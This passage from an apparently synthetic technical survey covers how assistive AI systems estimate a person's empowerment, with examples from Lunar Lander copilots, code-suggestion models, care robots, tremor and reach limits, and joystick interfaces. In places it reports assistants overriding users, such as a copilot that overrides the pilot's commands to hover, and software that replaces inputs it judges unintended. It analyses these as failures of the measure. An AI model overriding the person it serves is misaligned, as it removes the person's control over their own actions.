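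The bonus could not account for that loss, because its simulated flights apply each random command straight to the lander. A player's commands reach the lander only if the copilot lets them through. The estimate therefore also credits the person with the assistant's access to the thrusters. If a copilot overrode every command and kept the craft hovering, the player would have zero bits of empowerment. The bonus would stay high, though, because random commands simulated from that position would still scatter the lander widely.

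Something close to this happened when Du and colleagues set the weight too high. The copilot tended to override the pilot and hover. They tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 and found that 0.001 worked best. They attributed the hovering to too much emphasis on stability. A reviewer of their paper had asked whether the bonus would discourage landing, since simulated flights that start close to the ground tend to end in the same place. Both explanations are compatible with the one given here, that the estimate measured the lander's freedom of movement and counted it as the pilot's.

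The reviews raise two other points that limit what the results can show about people with different abilities. Both tests use very small sets of actions, and in both, being able to reach more states directly improves the chance of reaching the goal. Du and colleagues reply in their discussion that many useful applications have few actions, such as navigating with mobility devices and steadying utensils. A short list of actions does take less computation to simulate, but these devices are for people whose movements are restricted, so this is where a designer has the least reason to expect that every user can perform every action on the list.

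### Predicting what a programmer would type

Estimates for software assistants can also borrow from the assistant, by using its predictions as the person's actions, even though physical ability seems not to matter when anyone at a keyboard can type any character. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained language models to suggest code and used a model's own predictions in place of what the programmer would write.

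Their starting point is effective empowerment: how much information the programmer's next token, meaning the next short piece of text, carries about the rest of the program. Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of either side, so

I(next token; later text) ≤ H(next token)

If the next token is fully predictable, typing it involves no choice and can't carry information forward. An assistant can therefore write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. Predictable text has low empowerment, but unpredictable text may too, as when a programmer picks one of several equally good names for a variable.

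The entropy depends on the programmer's habits, which the assistant doesn't know. Ellis and colleagues assume that a pre-trained language model is a reasonable stand-in for the programmer, and estimate the entropy as −log2 of the probability that the model gives to the text in a sample program. For each training example, they find the longest stretch of text for which this estimate stays below a threshold η, and train the assistant to suggest it. The probabilities come from the assistant itself, before this training.

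In simulations, another language model played the programmer. It accepted or rejected each suggestion, then added up to 10 tokens of its own. With η at 0.32, the training examples contained only text to which the model assigned a probability of at least 80%. On 554 competition problems, a simulated programmer built on Google's Gemma model solved 17.6% with a small Llama assistant, against 7.0% with the best of the alternative assistants. With a larger Llama model as the programmer, the figures were 28.2% and 17.0%. The advantage was smaller for one of the other assistants, at 21.8% against 19.8%, a difference about the size of the standard error.

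Eighteen people then tried the trained assistant and, for comparison, an untrained one that could suggest at most 20 tokens at a time. After a pilot, Ellis and colleagues set η to 4, which allows suggestions with a probability as low as 6%. Most participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained assistant's, and afterwards deleted 9.6 characters per accepted suggestion instead of 12.9. The trained assistant also interrupted less, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333.

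Neither test shows what happens when the assistant's predictions fit the programmer badly. In the simulations, the assistant learned from sample programs written by the same model that played the programmer, so the two always matched. The human participants surely wrote differently from Gemma, and the method still worked, which is some evidence that it tolerates a mismatch. But the study did not measure how much they differed, and all the participants worked on a Python problem in an ordinary editor.

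A model that predicts a programmer's text badly overestimates its entropy on average, so the assistant tends to say too little. If the programmer writes with probabilities P and the model predicts with probabilities Q, the average of −log2 Q over the programmer's own text is H(P) + D(P‖Q), and the divergence D is never negative. This holds only if the text comes from the programmer who will get the help, and the estimate can be far too low when it comes from somebody else.

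A beginner might know loops but not the compact one-line form that experienced Python programmers prefer. If the model gives the one-line form a probability of 95%, or 0.07 bits, the assistant fills it in. Without the assistant, the beginner would have written one of two equally likely loops, a 1-bit choice that the estimate treats as already settled. Later, the model assigns equal probability to four ways of continuing the program, so the assistant stops to leave the beginner a 2-bit decision. If the beginner can write only one of the four, the decision is worth 0 bits.

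If the beginner can read code that they couldn't write, the suggestion extends their reach, because they can recognise a good line and accept it. If they can't read it, they can still press the key to accept it, but they can't tell what they are choosing, and the program then contains a line that they can't safely change. The lay summary of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, in the version for the ICML conference, describes the training text as what the model is confident "every human would write". A model's confidence is based on the text it has seen, so this claim is least likely to be true of programmers who write differently from that text.

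One of the scores also depends on an assumption about ability. Ellis and colleagues multiply each success by 0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written), which weights a written token five times as heavily as a read one. Suppose one assistant gets the programmer to a correct solution after reading 400 tokens and writing 20, and another after reading 100 and writing 100. The first scores 0.95 and the second 0.94. For a programmer who finds reading as laborious as writing, with both weights at 0.5, the second would score higher, at 0.90 against 0.81. Ellis and colleagues chose the weights because checking text is often easier than producing it. That is plausible for most people, but individuals can differ from the average.

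Dieckow and Murena study a similar setting, in which an assistant offers suggestions and the user decides. They show that suggesting the best action for the task can leave users worse off than no help at all. Their method estimates how likely the user is to accept a suggestion, and what the user will do otherwise. The mismatch there concerns how people decide rather than what they are able to do, but a suggestion a person can't carry out seems at least as useless as one they misjudge.

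### Experiments that come close

An experiment could directly test the effect of borrowing the assistant's own actions by keeping the person the same, giving the assistant different lists of what that person can do, and comparing the help it gives. No published experiment appears to have done this for empowerment. Freedman and colleagues varied how the robot's list of the person's options differed from the person's actual options, but their robots were inferring goals rather than estimating empowerment.

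*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* comes closest to testing this error, but its experiments varied what the assistant could do and kept the bystander's possible actions fixed. They measured how often, across 400 random layouts of a 5-by-5 grid, a bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. When the assistant maximised its user's empowerment, this happened in 43% of layouts if the assistant could only push boxes, 56% if it could also pull them, and 31% if it could move any box from a distance. The assistant's abilities therefore made a considerable difference to the bystander, but greater ability did not always cause more harm.

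One comparison suggests that an assistant's assumptions about another person can change how it treats them. In the last set of layouts, the assistant could also freeze the bystander for three steps. There was a loss in 27% of layouts with the assistant that maximised its user's empowerment and in 96% with one that inferred its user's goal. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, who ran the experiments, hypothesise that the first assistant had little reason to freeze anyone because its estimate already assumed a bystander who moved at random, while the second treated the bystander's movements as interference. The two assistants also had different objectives, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the assumption.

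Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the bystander had previously lost out, but it significantly reduced the user's success. They doubt that the approach would extend to many bystanders, partly because it may be unrealistic to expect an assistant to know what actions each of them can take.

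An older paper, *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), studied agents that learn to cooperate by playing with themselves or with other artificial agents. Agents that assume a partner is optimal, or similar to them, can settle on ways of working together that people don't understand, and they also fail to understand people. The paper used a game based on Overcooked, a multiplayer cooking game, on which *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* later tested empowerment. The agents wrongly assumed that a person would play as they did, which is again an assumption about behaviour rather than physical ability.

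The lander would suit the missing experiment because its simulated pilots already exist. For the pilot who never fires the main thruster, researchers could train one copilot with simulated flights that use all six commands and another with flights that use only the lateral thrusters, then count the landings. If the second copilot landed more often, the difference would show how much performance is lost by estimating the pilot's control from the assistant's commands. The second copilot might instead do worse, since flights with the main thruster may reward a copilot for keeping the craft at a safe height, which this pilot can't do alone. A third copilot could receive a bonus for flying slowly and upright, regardless of what any pilot can do. If it landed as often as the others, estimating the pilot's control would have added nothing beyond what that simpler bonus provides.

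## Limits of strength, reach and precision

An assistant can have the right list of a person's actions and still be wrong about what those actions do. A person can push a door that is too heavy for them to open, reach for a shelf that is too high, or aim at one key and hit the one next to it. Pushing, reaching and pressing all belong on the list, so the error is in the action-effect model.

Limits of strength, reach and body size make some outcomes impossible for a person, such as opening a door that is too heavy for them. Imprecision makes outcomes less reliable. For example, a person may be able to press every key on a panel but sometimes press the wrong one.

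*Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019), a simulator for training care robots, includes limits on a person's strength, reach and precision. It simulates weakness by multiplying each joint's maximum force by a factor between 0.25 and 1, and limited movement by multiplying each joint's range by a factor between 0.5 and 1. It simulates tremor by adding an offset of up to 20 degrees that changes direction at every time step.

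This simulated tremor need not reduce empowerment, because the size of the offset is fixed for each simulated person. Anyone who knows the offset can work out from the arm's position where the person meant to put it. Only the unpredictable part of a tremor makes it harder to infer the person's choice from the outcome.

### Limits that remove outcomes

An assistant that overlooks a hard limit counts options the person can't use. These limits are hard to describe accurately because how far a person can move one joint depends on the position of the others. Keyvanian, Johnson and Figueroa (2023), in *Learning Realistic Joint Space Boundaries for Range of Motion Analysis*, point out that physicians and researchers have relied on a separate range for each joint. Suppose a designer divides the movement of the shoulder and the elbow into ten positions each and treats them as independent, so that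 the model allows 100 arm positions. If the person can manage only 60 of them, the estimate is too high by log2(100/60), or about 0.74 bits, even though the range for each joint is correct.

Keyvanian and colleagues instead fitted a boundary to motion-capture recordings of people moving their arms. Erickson and colleagues used a neural network trained on similar recordings to recognise impossible arm positions. When a simulated arm is about to move into an impossible position, the simulator keeps it where it is, much as a wall stops the agent in the maze.

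### Nine keys or four switches

Suppose an assistant is choosing a control panel for a person's television. One panel has nine adjacent keys in a ring, one for each channel. The person's hand is unsteady, so each press lands on the intended key or on either neighbour, with a probability of 1/3 each. The other has only four switches, for four of the channels, but they are far enough apart that the person always hits the right one.

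An assistant that assumes precise hands credits the ring with log2 9, or 3.17 bits. The correct figure subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the person has decided where to aim:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A) = log2 9 − log2 3 = 1.58 bits

The first term is largest when the person aims at all nine keys equally often. The second term is the same for every key, so no other way of choosing keys does better.

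This is the same as three reliable choices, which the person can make by aiming only at keys 1, 4 and 7. A press aimed at key 1 lands on 9, 1 or 2, one aimed at key 4 lands on 3, 4 or 5, and one aimed at key 7 lands on 6, 7 or 8. These groups don't overlap, so the key that responds always shows which of the three keys the person aimed at.

The four switches give the person 2 bits of empowerment, and the assistant estimates this correctly. But it overestimates the ring by 1.58 bits, which is more than the switches' true advantage of 0.42 bits, so it installs the ring.

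A person with a steady hand who could reach only three of the nine keys would also have 1.58 bits. Moving the panel closer could help this person but not the one with the unsteady hand. Spreading the keys further apart would help the person with the unsteady hand but might put more keys out of the other person's reach. Both people have the same number of bits, so the assistant has to know which limit a person has before it can choose between these changes.

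Everyone's movements are somewhat imprecise. Trendafilov and Polani (2019), in *Information-theoretic Sensorimotor Foundations of Fitts' Law*, note that noise corrupts the neural signals people use to locate a target, plan a movement and carry it out. Trendafilov, Polani and Murray-Smith (2015) proposed using empowerment to choose between designs like these two panels, because it combines noise, delays and errors in a single quantity.

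Empowerment can fall sharply even when the list of actions stays the same. In an earlier experiment, described in *Information-theoretic characterization of uncertainty in manual control*, Trendafilov and Murray-Smith (2013) had 12 people steer a car along a moving road on a phone. The players always had three commands (left, right and neutral), so without disturbances their empowerment over one step was log2 3, or 1.58 bits. Random disturbances to the car's position reduced it to 0.49 bits, and adding a delay of ten time steps reduced it to 0.06 bits. An assistant that only counted commands would have reported 1.58 bits in all three cases.

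The players made fewer errors and spent less time off the road in the version without disturbances than in either of the other two. Nine of them liked that version best, and seven liked the delayed one least. The results support the idea that lost precision matters to people, but the experiment tested only three levels of empowerment. The noise came from the game, so the results do not come from a test of people with unsteady hands.

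As the disturbances grew, four of the players moved their fingers nearly 20% less, while three moved them at least 20% more. Capacity is the same for all of them, but a measure based on actual behaviour might differ between them.

### Noise that looks like control

Trendafilov and Murray-Smith also give the example of a window with an OK button and a Cancel button. If each button produces either result with equal probability, the user has zero empowerment, even though the entropy of the result is 1 bit. The same mismatch occurs for the person who ends up in a random room.

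If each button usually works but has the other's effect with probability e, the capacity is 1 + e log2 e + (1 − e) log2(1 − e). In the table, the user presses both buttons equally often, and the two results are at positions 0 and 10 so that they have a variance.

| Error rate | Capacity | Entropy of the result | Final-state variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 25 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 1 bit | 25 |
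| 25% | 0.19 bits | 1 bit | 25 |
| 50% | 0 bits | 1 bit | 25 |

Neither the entropy nor the variance changes as the user loses control, so an assistant that relied on either would have no reason to repair the buttons.

These measures can rise as control falls. Suppose the assistant simulates a person who takes ten steps in a corridor, each one metre forward or back at random. The variance of the final position is 10 square metres. If the assistant waxes the floor, so that the person also slips a metre forward or back at random with every step, the variance rises to 20. An assistant that maximised final-state variance would therefore have a reason to wax the floor.

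The variance of the final position S has two parts:

Var(S) = Var(E[S | A]) + E[Var(S | A)]

The first is the spread due to the choice of actions A, and the second is the spread that remains when the actions are fixed. This is why Du and colleagues have to assume that noise is weak and uniform. Uniform noise makes the second part the same for every option, so it doesn't affect the comparison, and weak noise keeps that part small. The waxed floor breaks both assumptions, and so would a choice between a panel that a person's hand can manage and one that it can't.

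When empowerment is estimated from final-state variance, a more accurate model of the body can produce a worse estimate. If the simulated person has precise hands, the measure leaves out the imprecision of real hands, but if the designer adds a realistic tremor, the measure counts the variance from the tremor as control.

The choice measures of Franzmeyer and colleagues have the same flaw, because entropy equals the information that actions carry only when their effects are certain. Counting reachable states doesn't fix this, since both results are still possible. Their simplest measure, the entropy of the person's next action, also gives 1 bit, because it assumes that different actions lead to different states.

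Scoring people by the variety of states they pass through can also penalise skill. In *Skilled motor control implies a low entropy of states*, Catenacci Volpi, Greaves and colleagues (2021) studied people balancing simulated pendulums of different lengths. They associate skilled control with varied actions that keep the pendulum in a narrow range of states. A beginner whose pendulum swings unpredictably could therefore score higher than an expert.

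Effective empowerment avoids this problem because it measures the information that actions carry, which excludes variation the actions don't explain. For someone who presses the two buttons equally often, it matches the table's capacity column.

Heitzig and Potham's goal-based measure penalises imprecision more than capacity does. They want a person who can choose between two certain outcomes to count as more powerful than one who can choose between two coin tosses. The measure therefore raises the probability of attaining each goal to a power (they suggest 2), adds the results and takes the logarithm. If the goals are the nine channels and delay doesn't matter, the ring scores log2(9 × (1/3)²), or 0 bits. If the goals are the four channels on the switches, the switches score 2 bits. But this measure also needs a correct action-effect model. If the model assumed precise hands, the ring would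 score 3.17 bits, the same as under capacity.

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) showed how to calculate capacity properly when positions vary continuously, but it still divided the possible actions into a finite list. It warns that a simple division soon becomes infeasible when actions have many dimensions, as the movements of an arm with several joints do.

### Plans that ignore what happens

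An assistant can also underestimate what an imprecise person can do if it overlooks their ability to notice a mistake and try again. The usual formula for empowerment treats a sequence of actions as a single choice, which the person makes in advance and carries out without checking the results along the way. Du et al. and Salge and Polani both define empowerment this way.

Suppose a person's attempt to move forward succeeds half the time, and they have two steps to end up exactly one cell ahead. If they plan to move once and then stay put, they succeed with probability 0.5. Planning to move twice gives the same probability, because they may advance two cells or none. But if they check their position after the first step and move again only if it failed, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

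The difference in bits is smaller. If the person can only step forward or stay put, their two-step empowerment is 0.56 bits with fixed plans and 0.63 bits when they can react to feedback. Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most situations and to make the calculation considerably harder.

*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) describes a case in which observing the surroundings while acting makes a large difference to an agent's empowerment. The agent moves in a small world where a narrow corridor leads to an open square laid out like a chessboard. On cells of one colour only left and right are safe, and on the other colour only up and down. Any other action sends the agent to a corner where it is stuck for a long time. Safe moves sometimes fail, so an agent that doesn't look soon loses track of which colour it is on.

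Gregor and colleagues calculated the agent's exact empowerment for fixed sequences of one to six actions. In the square it was low, and it fell as the sequences grew longer, so an agent that maximised this estimate would stay in the corridor. They compare following a fixed sequence to walking through a city with every movement chosen in advance, which would almost certainly get the walker run over. When the agent could observe each cell before acting, it learned to cross the square safely, and its empowerment there grew roughly quadratically with the number of steps.

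An assistant that used fixed plans to assess someone with an unsteady gait could make the same mistake. It might keep the person in a narrow hallway because it predicts they would stumble in an open room, even though they could cross the room by watching their footing.

Feedback can also make the ring better than the switches. With one press, the ring gives the person 1.58 bits and the switches give them 2. Suppose instead that they have time for four presses, can see the screen, and the television stays on the last channel selected. With the ring, they can aim for a channel and stop as soon as it appears. This works with a probability of 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80%, and gives them about 2.26 bits, more than the 2 bits of the switches. If they had to choose all four presses in advance, only the last would count, and the ring would still give them 1.58 bits.

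The benefit of feedback depends on what the person can perceive. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* proves a related limit for controllers that try to make a system's state more predictable. Each bit of information the controller gathers adds at most one bit to the reduction in uncertainty that the best fixed plan could achieve. If the person choosing a channel couldn't see or hear the television, they wouldn't know when to stop, and the extra presses wouldn't help.

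There is a version of empowerment that allows for feedback. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) describes how Capdepuy replaced ordinary mutual information with directed information:

I(A → O) = Σ I(A_1, …, A_n; O_n | O_1, …, O_(n−1))

Here O_n is what the agent observes after its nth action. Each term measures how much the actions so far reveal about the next observation, beyond what earlier observations revealed. The agent may choose each action in response to what it has seen. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) adopts this version as the more general starting point.

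Heitzig and Potham's goal-based measure allows for feedback without a separate correction. It calculates the chance of attaining a goal one step at a time, and the modelled person chooses an action in each new state, so the result includes the chance of succeeding on a second attempt after a failure.

### Measured models of reach

Estimating a person's empowerment more accurately requires better data about their body. Lagomarsino and Tassi (2025) observe in *Towards Online Robot Interaction Adaptation to Human Upper-limb Mobility Impairments* that most methods for robots that work alongside people assume the user is able-bodied, even if they adjust for limb length.

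Liu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, tested what a robot gains from a personal model of reach. They recorded the arm movements of 11 people aged 20 to 30, first unrestricted and then with elastic bands that imitated three kinds of impairment. They discarded one recording, which left 43 simulated "users". An occupational therapist scored each user on two standard clinical tests of arm function. Liu and colleagues then trained a model to predict from these scores which combinations of four joint angles a user could reach, so a new user would need only the clinical tests, not motion capture.

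The model predicted reach for people and impairments not in its training data significantly better than a model that treated everybody alike. But it could not distinguish between people with the same imitated impairment, so the clinical scores may miss individual differences that matter to an assistant.

Five of the participants then put the bands back on and took a television remote, a medicine bottle and a water bottle from a real robot arm. The robot chose where to hold each object using either the personal model or a fixed guess that the person could reach 30 cm or 10 cm from their resting position. With the personal model, participants grasped the object significantly more often than with the 30 cm guess, and felt that they used their own physical abilities significantly more than with the 10 cm guess.

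The two guesses correspond to overestimating and underestimating a person's empowerment. With the 30 cm guess, the robot offered objects at places the person could not use, while with the 10 cm guess it did reaching that the person could have done. This is evidence that a wrong model of reach changes how well a robot helps, although Liu and colleagues' robot did not calculate empowerment. The sample was small, and none of the participants had the impairments they imitated.

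The robot can also take the measurements itself. Semeraro, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026), in *Active Perception of Upper-Limb Functional Mobility through Human-Robot Handovers*, had a robot hold out an object in up to 25 places and compare the person's posture with a body model's predictions. The robot estimated how restricted the shoulder and elbow were, each on a scale from 0 to 1. In 1,600 simulated cases, the average error was about 0.05 when the elbow was severely restricted and 0.085 when it was not. The simulation favoured the method, because the same body model produced the movements and interpreted them.

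In trials with one real participant, the estimate for an unrestricted elbow was off by as much as 0.4. Semeraro and colleagues explain that the participant could bring a hand close to the object by moving the shoulder, and so used the elbow little. An assistant that relied on this estimate would underestimate the person's reach in places where reaching depends more on the elbow.

Both models estimate which positions a person can reach, but not how reliably the person can act there. Liu and colleagues also tried a cautious setting in which the robot treats a position as reachable only if the model gives at least a 95% probability that the person can reach it. That probability concerns the person's range of movement. Even if a person with a severe tremor could certainly reach all nine keys on the television panel, they might still press the wrong one two times in three.

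*Task-centric Optimization of Configurations for Assistive Robots* (Kapusta and Kemp, 2018) suggests how much this omission could matter. In its simulations, a robot helped a person in a wheelchair or a bed with nine tasks, working from information that contained errors about where things were. When the robot chose any position from which it could reach every target in theory, it succeeded 50.4% of the time. The paper's own method, which also favours positions that leave the robot's arm more freedom to move, succeeded 90.6% of the time. That method can also use several positions for one task, which may explain part of the improvement. The study concerns the robot's reach, but a person may likewise find a switch at the edge of their reach harder to hit than one close by.

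To choose between the two television panels, an assistant would need a different kind of measurement. The person could aim at each key many times while the assistant recorded which key responded. The resulting nine-by-nine table would supply the probabilities in the formula for capacity. The assistant could then use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to calculate the person's empowerment, even if their errors varied from key to key.

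## Limits of the controls a person uses

An assistant can use a table of key presses to work out how well a person operates a panel, but what the person can do in the world also depends on the devices behind the panel. A person acting through an interface, the device that turns their movements into commands, can take only the actions that the interface can pass on, even if the machine it controls can do far more.

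### From intention to outcome

Suppose a person wants to lift a cup with a robot arm attached to their wheelchair. They decide to raise the arm's gripper, then push a joystick, which sends a command. The arm moves and the cup rises. Information about the person's choice can be lost at any of these stages. Their hand may slip, the joystick may register only four directions, or the arm may already have moved as far as it can.

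According to the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, later stages of a process can't restore information that an earlier stage has lost. If a joystick sends the same command for a gentle push and a firm one, the arm it controls can't respond differently to them. The person's control over the world therefore can't exceed the amount of information that the most limited stage can transmit.

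Two links in series can carry less information than either link alone, because errors accumulate. Suppose a person choosing between two buttons hits the wrong one 10% of the time, and a faulty wireless link swaps the two signals 10% of the time. Each link alone would carry 0.53 bits. Together they give the wrong result 18% of the time, which leaves 0.32 bits.

The command scheme may limit what a person can do more than their body or the device does. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, compared three devices for driving powered wheelchairs: a joystick, a set of head-operated switches, and a sip-and-puff device, which responds to breath through a straw. When the joystick and head switches were given the sip-and-puff device's simpler command scheme, people performed worse with them, and performance became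 similar across all three devices.

The limit can be tighter when commands and feedback share one narrow connection. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) considers an agent that interacts with its surroundings only through a record of at most b bits. The influence of its actions on what it observes, plus the influence of its observations on what it does, can't exceed b bits. When someone steers a distant robot over a poor connection, camera images and commands may have to share the same limited capacity. A person who can see the robot directly gets feedback through a separate channel, so this limit wouldn't apply to them in the same form.

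### One switch and a robot arm

The robot arm that Tao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used in *LAMS* can move its gripper in six directions, rotate it in six, and open or close it, which makes 14 commands. If a user could give any of these commands at each step, three steps would allow 14³ = 2,744 sequences, or at most 11.4 bits of empowerment.

Suppose the user has one switch and can press it once, at step 1, 2 or 3, or not at all. That makes four patterns, so the user's empowerment is at most 2 bits, however the designer connects the switch to the arm. An assistant that assumed the user could send any of the arm's commands could overestimate their empowerment by as much as 9.4 bits.

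That assistant might decide to clear the table around the arm. If this doubled the number of places the gripper could reach in three steps from 200 to 400, the assistant's estimate would rise from 7.6 bits to 8.6. But the user's four patterns would still lead to at most four outcomes, which limits the user's empowerment to 2 bits. Clearing the table could help only if the clutter had made two of the patterns end in the same way. A better interface or more time could raise the limit itself.

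| Change | Patterns available to the user | Most the user can have |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 bits |
| Clear the table | 4 | 2 bits |
| Add a second switch, still with one press in total | 7 | 2.81 bits |
| Let the user press the switch at any or all of the three steps | 8 | 3 bits |
| Allow seven steps, still with one press | 8 | 3 bits |

A user limited to a single press would need 2,743 steps to match the arm's 2,744 sequences. If they could choose whether to press at every step, 12 steps would be enough.

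The number of bits doesn't determine which outcomes the user gets. A designer could connect the four patterns to small movements of the gripper or to whole tasks, such as fetching a drink, and the user would have 2 bits either way. *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that a person with limited mobility directs through a mouth-operated game controller. The operator can steer the robot continuously or give it high-level commands, either by pointing and clicking or by voice. With a high-level command, the robot fills in details that would take a long time to enter through the interface.

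The designer still has to choose the right tasks. A user with eight possible goals and only four patterns must use the same pattern for at least two goals, so the robot can't tell those goals apart. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call this goal-policy aliasing.

### Sharing one joystick among many movements

Many people have more than one switch but still have fewer controls than their robot arm has movements. The usual solution is mode switching, in which one joystick controls different movements at different times. *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching* (Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2016) describes how this works on the JACO, a commercial wheelchair-mounted arm. The JACO has seven movements to control, including the gripper, but its joystick has three axes. The joystick moves the hand in one mode, turns the wrist in another and works the fingers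 in a third. The user presses buttons on the joystick to change modes.

Each mode change takes time the user could have spent moving the arm. Suppose the user controls the arm with 14 commands through a joystick that has four directions and a button for selecting the next mode, and each input takes one step. With five possible inputs per step, the user can produce at most 5³ = 125 patterns in three steps, or just under 7 bits. An assistant that modelled the arm but not the joystick could estimate the user's empowerment at 11.4 bits over the same three steps.

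The assistant also has to keep track of the current mode. If the gripper surrounds a cup while the joystick is in the mode that moves the hand, the user can't close the gripper on the next step. Pressing the button changes the user's options even though the arm stays in the same position.

In a study by Herlant and colleagues, six able-bodied people used a similar arm to dial a telephone number, pour water and unscrew a jar, and spent 17.4% of their time changing modes. The average switch took between 1 and 3.2 seconds, depending on the modes involved. The participants didn't get significantly faster at switching over about half an hour and more than 100 switches.

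Three people who used a JACO robotic arm at home every day reported that basic tasks such as eating took so many movements that they often gave up and relied on their caregivers. A capacity calculation with a long enough horizon would still count eating with the arm as something they could do, because capacity doesn't account for effort.

The time it takes to switch modes also changes what people choose to do. In another experiment, Herlant and colleagues had people steer a dot around obstacles, with one mode for horizontal movement and another for vertical. When switching was instant, nearly everyone took a short diagonal tunnel. When each switch took one or two seconds, some took a longer route that needed fewer switches. Both routes lead to the same place, so an assistant that counted only final positions over a long horizon would rate fast and slow switching the same.

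Recent designs reduce mode switching without changing the joystick. *Point and Go* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lets the user turn the gripper and then drive it in the direction it points, all within one mode. Eleven non-disabled people who tried this on three kitchen tasks averaged 76.8 seconds and 7.4 switches per task, compared with 111.9 seconds and 11.1 switches using standard modes. They also tried a learned control scheme with no modes, which took 126.8 seconds on average, so removing the switches doesn't by itself make an arm faster to use.

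Tao and colleagues instead used a language model, GPT-4o, to select what the four joystick directions would do next whenever the user paused for 1.5 seconds. It also learned from the user's corrections. Ten people in their early twenties used it to pour water and shelve a book. By their third attempt, they made 71% fewer manual switches when pouring and 64% fewer when shelving than with standard modes. Tao and colleagues did not analyse completion times. GPT-4o made mistakes, such as often confusing two kinds of rotation, that newer models may not make. Stopping to rest would also trigger a new selection of controls, which is a problem for people with limited strength.

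A designer can also replace the joystick with an interface that carries more information, but the new interface may occupy a part of the body that the person needs for something else. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) argues for sensors that read the electrical activity of muscles, on the grounds that people are less free to look around while they steer a robot with head movements. An assistant that treated looking around and steering as independent abilities would count combinations that the person can't perform.

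### Commands the person did not intend

Before a command reaches the machine, the person may misremember which input does what, or remember correctly but produce a different input. Gopinath and colleagues measured both kinds of error in 10 people using a sip-and-puff device, which distinguishes hard and soft sips and hard and soft puffs. Two of these inputs moved a simulated robot, one in each direction, and the other two changed modes. To test memory, the researchers showed each person an action and asked for the matching input. To test execution, they named an input and asked the person to produce it.

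If a sip-and-puff device always distinguished sips from puffs but confused hard and soft breaths a quarter of the time, its four inputs would carry 1.19 bits per step instead of 2.

Gopinath and colleagues combined each person's error rates with predictions of what someone following the route would do next. When their software inferred with high confidence that an input was unintended, it blocked the input or replaced it with the one the person probably meant. The participants completed 360 trials, a third without help, a third with blocking and a third with replacement.

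Replacement significantly improved completion times, success rates and participants' workload ratings. Trials with blocking took the longest, because the robot did nothing until the person found the right input. The task needed five mode switches, and participants without help sometimes used three times as many even when they succeeded.

Better results don't necessarily mean the person has more control. The software knew the route, and therefore the best action at each point, so it could replace the commands of someone who wanted to go elsewhere. As with the copilot in Lunar Lander, an estimate of empowerment has to use the commands that reach the robot after any correction.

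Poor control can also be frustrating. Trendafilov and Murray-Smith asked players to rate their frustration after each version of their phone driving game. The average rating rose each time empowerment fell, and the overall effect was statistically significant. But the display changed along with the controls, so the players may have been reacting partly to what they saw. The display was more erratic in the version with random disturbances, and it showed the car as a wider cloud of points in the delayed version.

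The players did about equally well in the two harder versions, although they had much less empowerment in the one with the delay. Most of them learned to anticipate where the road would go, which probably helped them cope with the delay. The one-step calculation did not include this skill.

### Fitting the interface to the person

Instead of measuring every link, an assistant could try several interfaces and keep the one through which the person's commands have the clearest effect. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, developed an early method of this kind. It scores an interface by

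I(X; S, S′) = I(X; S) + I(X; S′ | S)

where X is the person's command, S is the state before it and S′ is the state after it. The last term measures how much the command affects what happens next. The term I(X; S) measures how consistently the person responds to each situation.

Reddy and colleagues included the measure of consistency because influence alone doesn't show whether an interface is confusing. If someone scrambled the letters on a keyboard, each key would still produce exactly one character, so the typist's influence wouldn't change. Reddy and colleagues assume that people give more erratic commands when an interface confuses them, which lowers the score.

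Reddy and colleagues tested the score on recordings of people using keyboards and eye trackers to type, control a simulated robot arm and play Lunar Lander. It predicted success in four of the five sets of recordings, and the average rank correlation was 0.43. In one set of Lunar Lander recordings, the correlation was at first strongly negative. To keep players from crashing, a copilot was ignoring many of their commands, which reduced their influence over the next moment but increased it later in the game. The correlation became positive when they measured influence at the end of the game instead.

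The score can also be used to adjust an interface while people are using it. In one experiment, twelve people moved a cursor with a mouse whose directions the software had rotated by a random angle. In less than half an hour, the method found settings that let them reach targets faster than random rotations did. It usually settled on either no rotation or a rotation of 180 degrees, which reverses every movement. People can learn to use a reversed mouse, and it scores the same as a normal one if they use both equally consistently.

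The method doesn't need a list of the person's physical abilities. In a further test, one of the researchers played Lunar Lander with hand gestures. Some of the random starting interfaces required awkward hand positions, but after 200 games the method had found comfortable gestures that let the player usually avoid a crash and occasionally land. The finished interface couldn't fire the left thruster alone, but the player could descend without doing so. The result is promising for people with unusual movements, though it comes from a single expert user.

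A person's movements can be consistent without being under their control. If a person's arm jerks whenever the robot moves suddenly, the jerk is a predictable response to the state and can raise the score, even though the person didn't choose it.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that goal revelation has a related limit, since it can be high even when users never get what they ask for. Suppose a robot brings the telephone whenever its user asks for a drink, and a drink whenever they ask for the telephone. An observer can still work out exactly what the user wanted, so goal revelation is as high as with a correct interface. The score in *First Contact* would fall if the user became confused and gave erratic commands, but it might not if they kept repeating the same requests.

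Detecting this fault requires a record of whether people achieve their goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest monitoring deployed systems by comparing people's success rate with the rate expected by chance.

### What people believe the controls do

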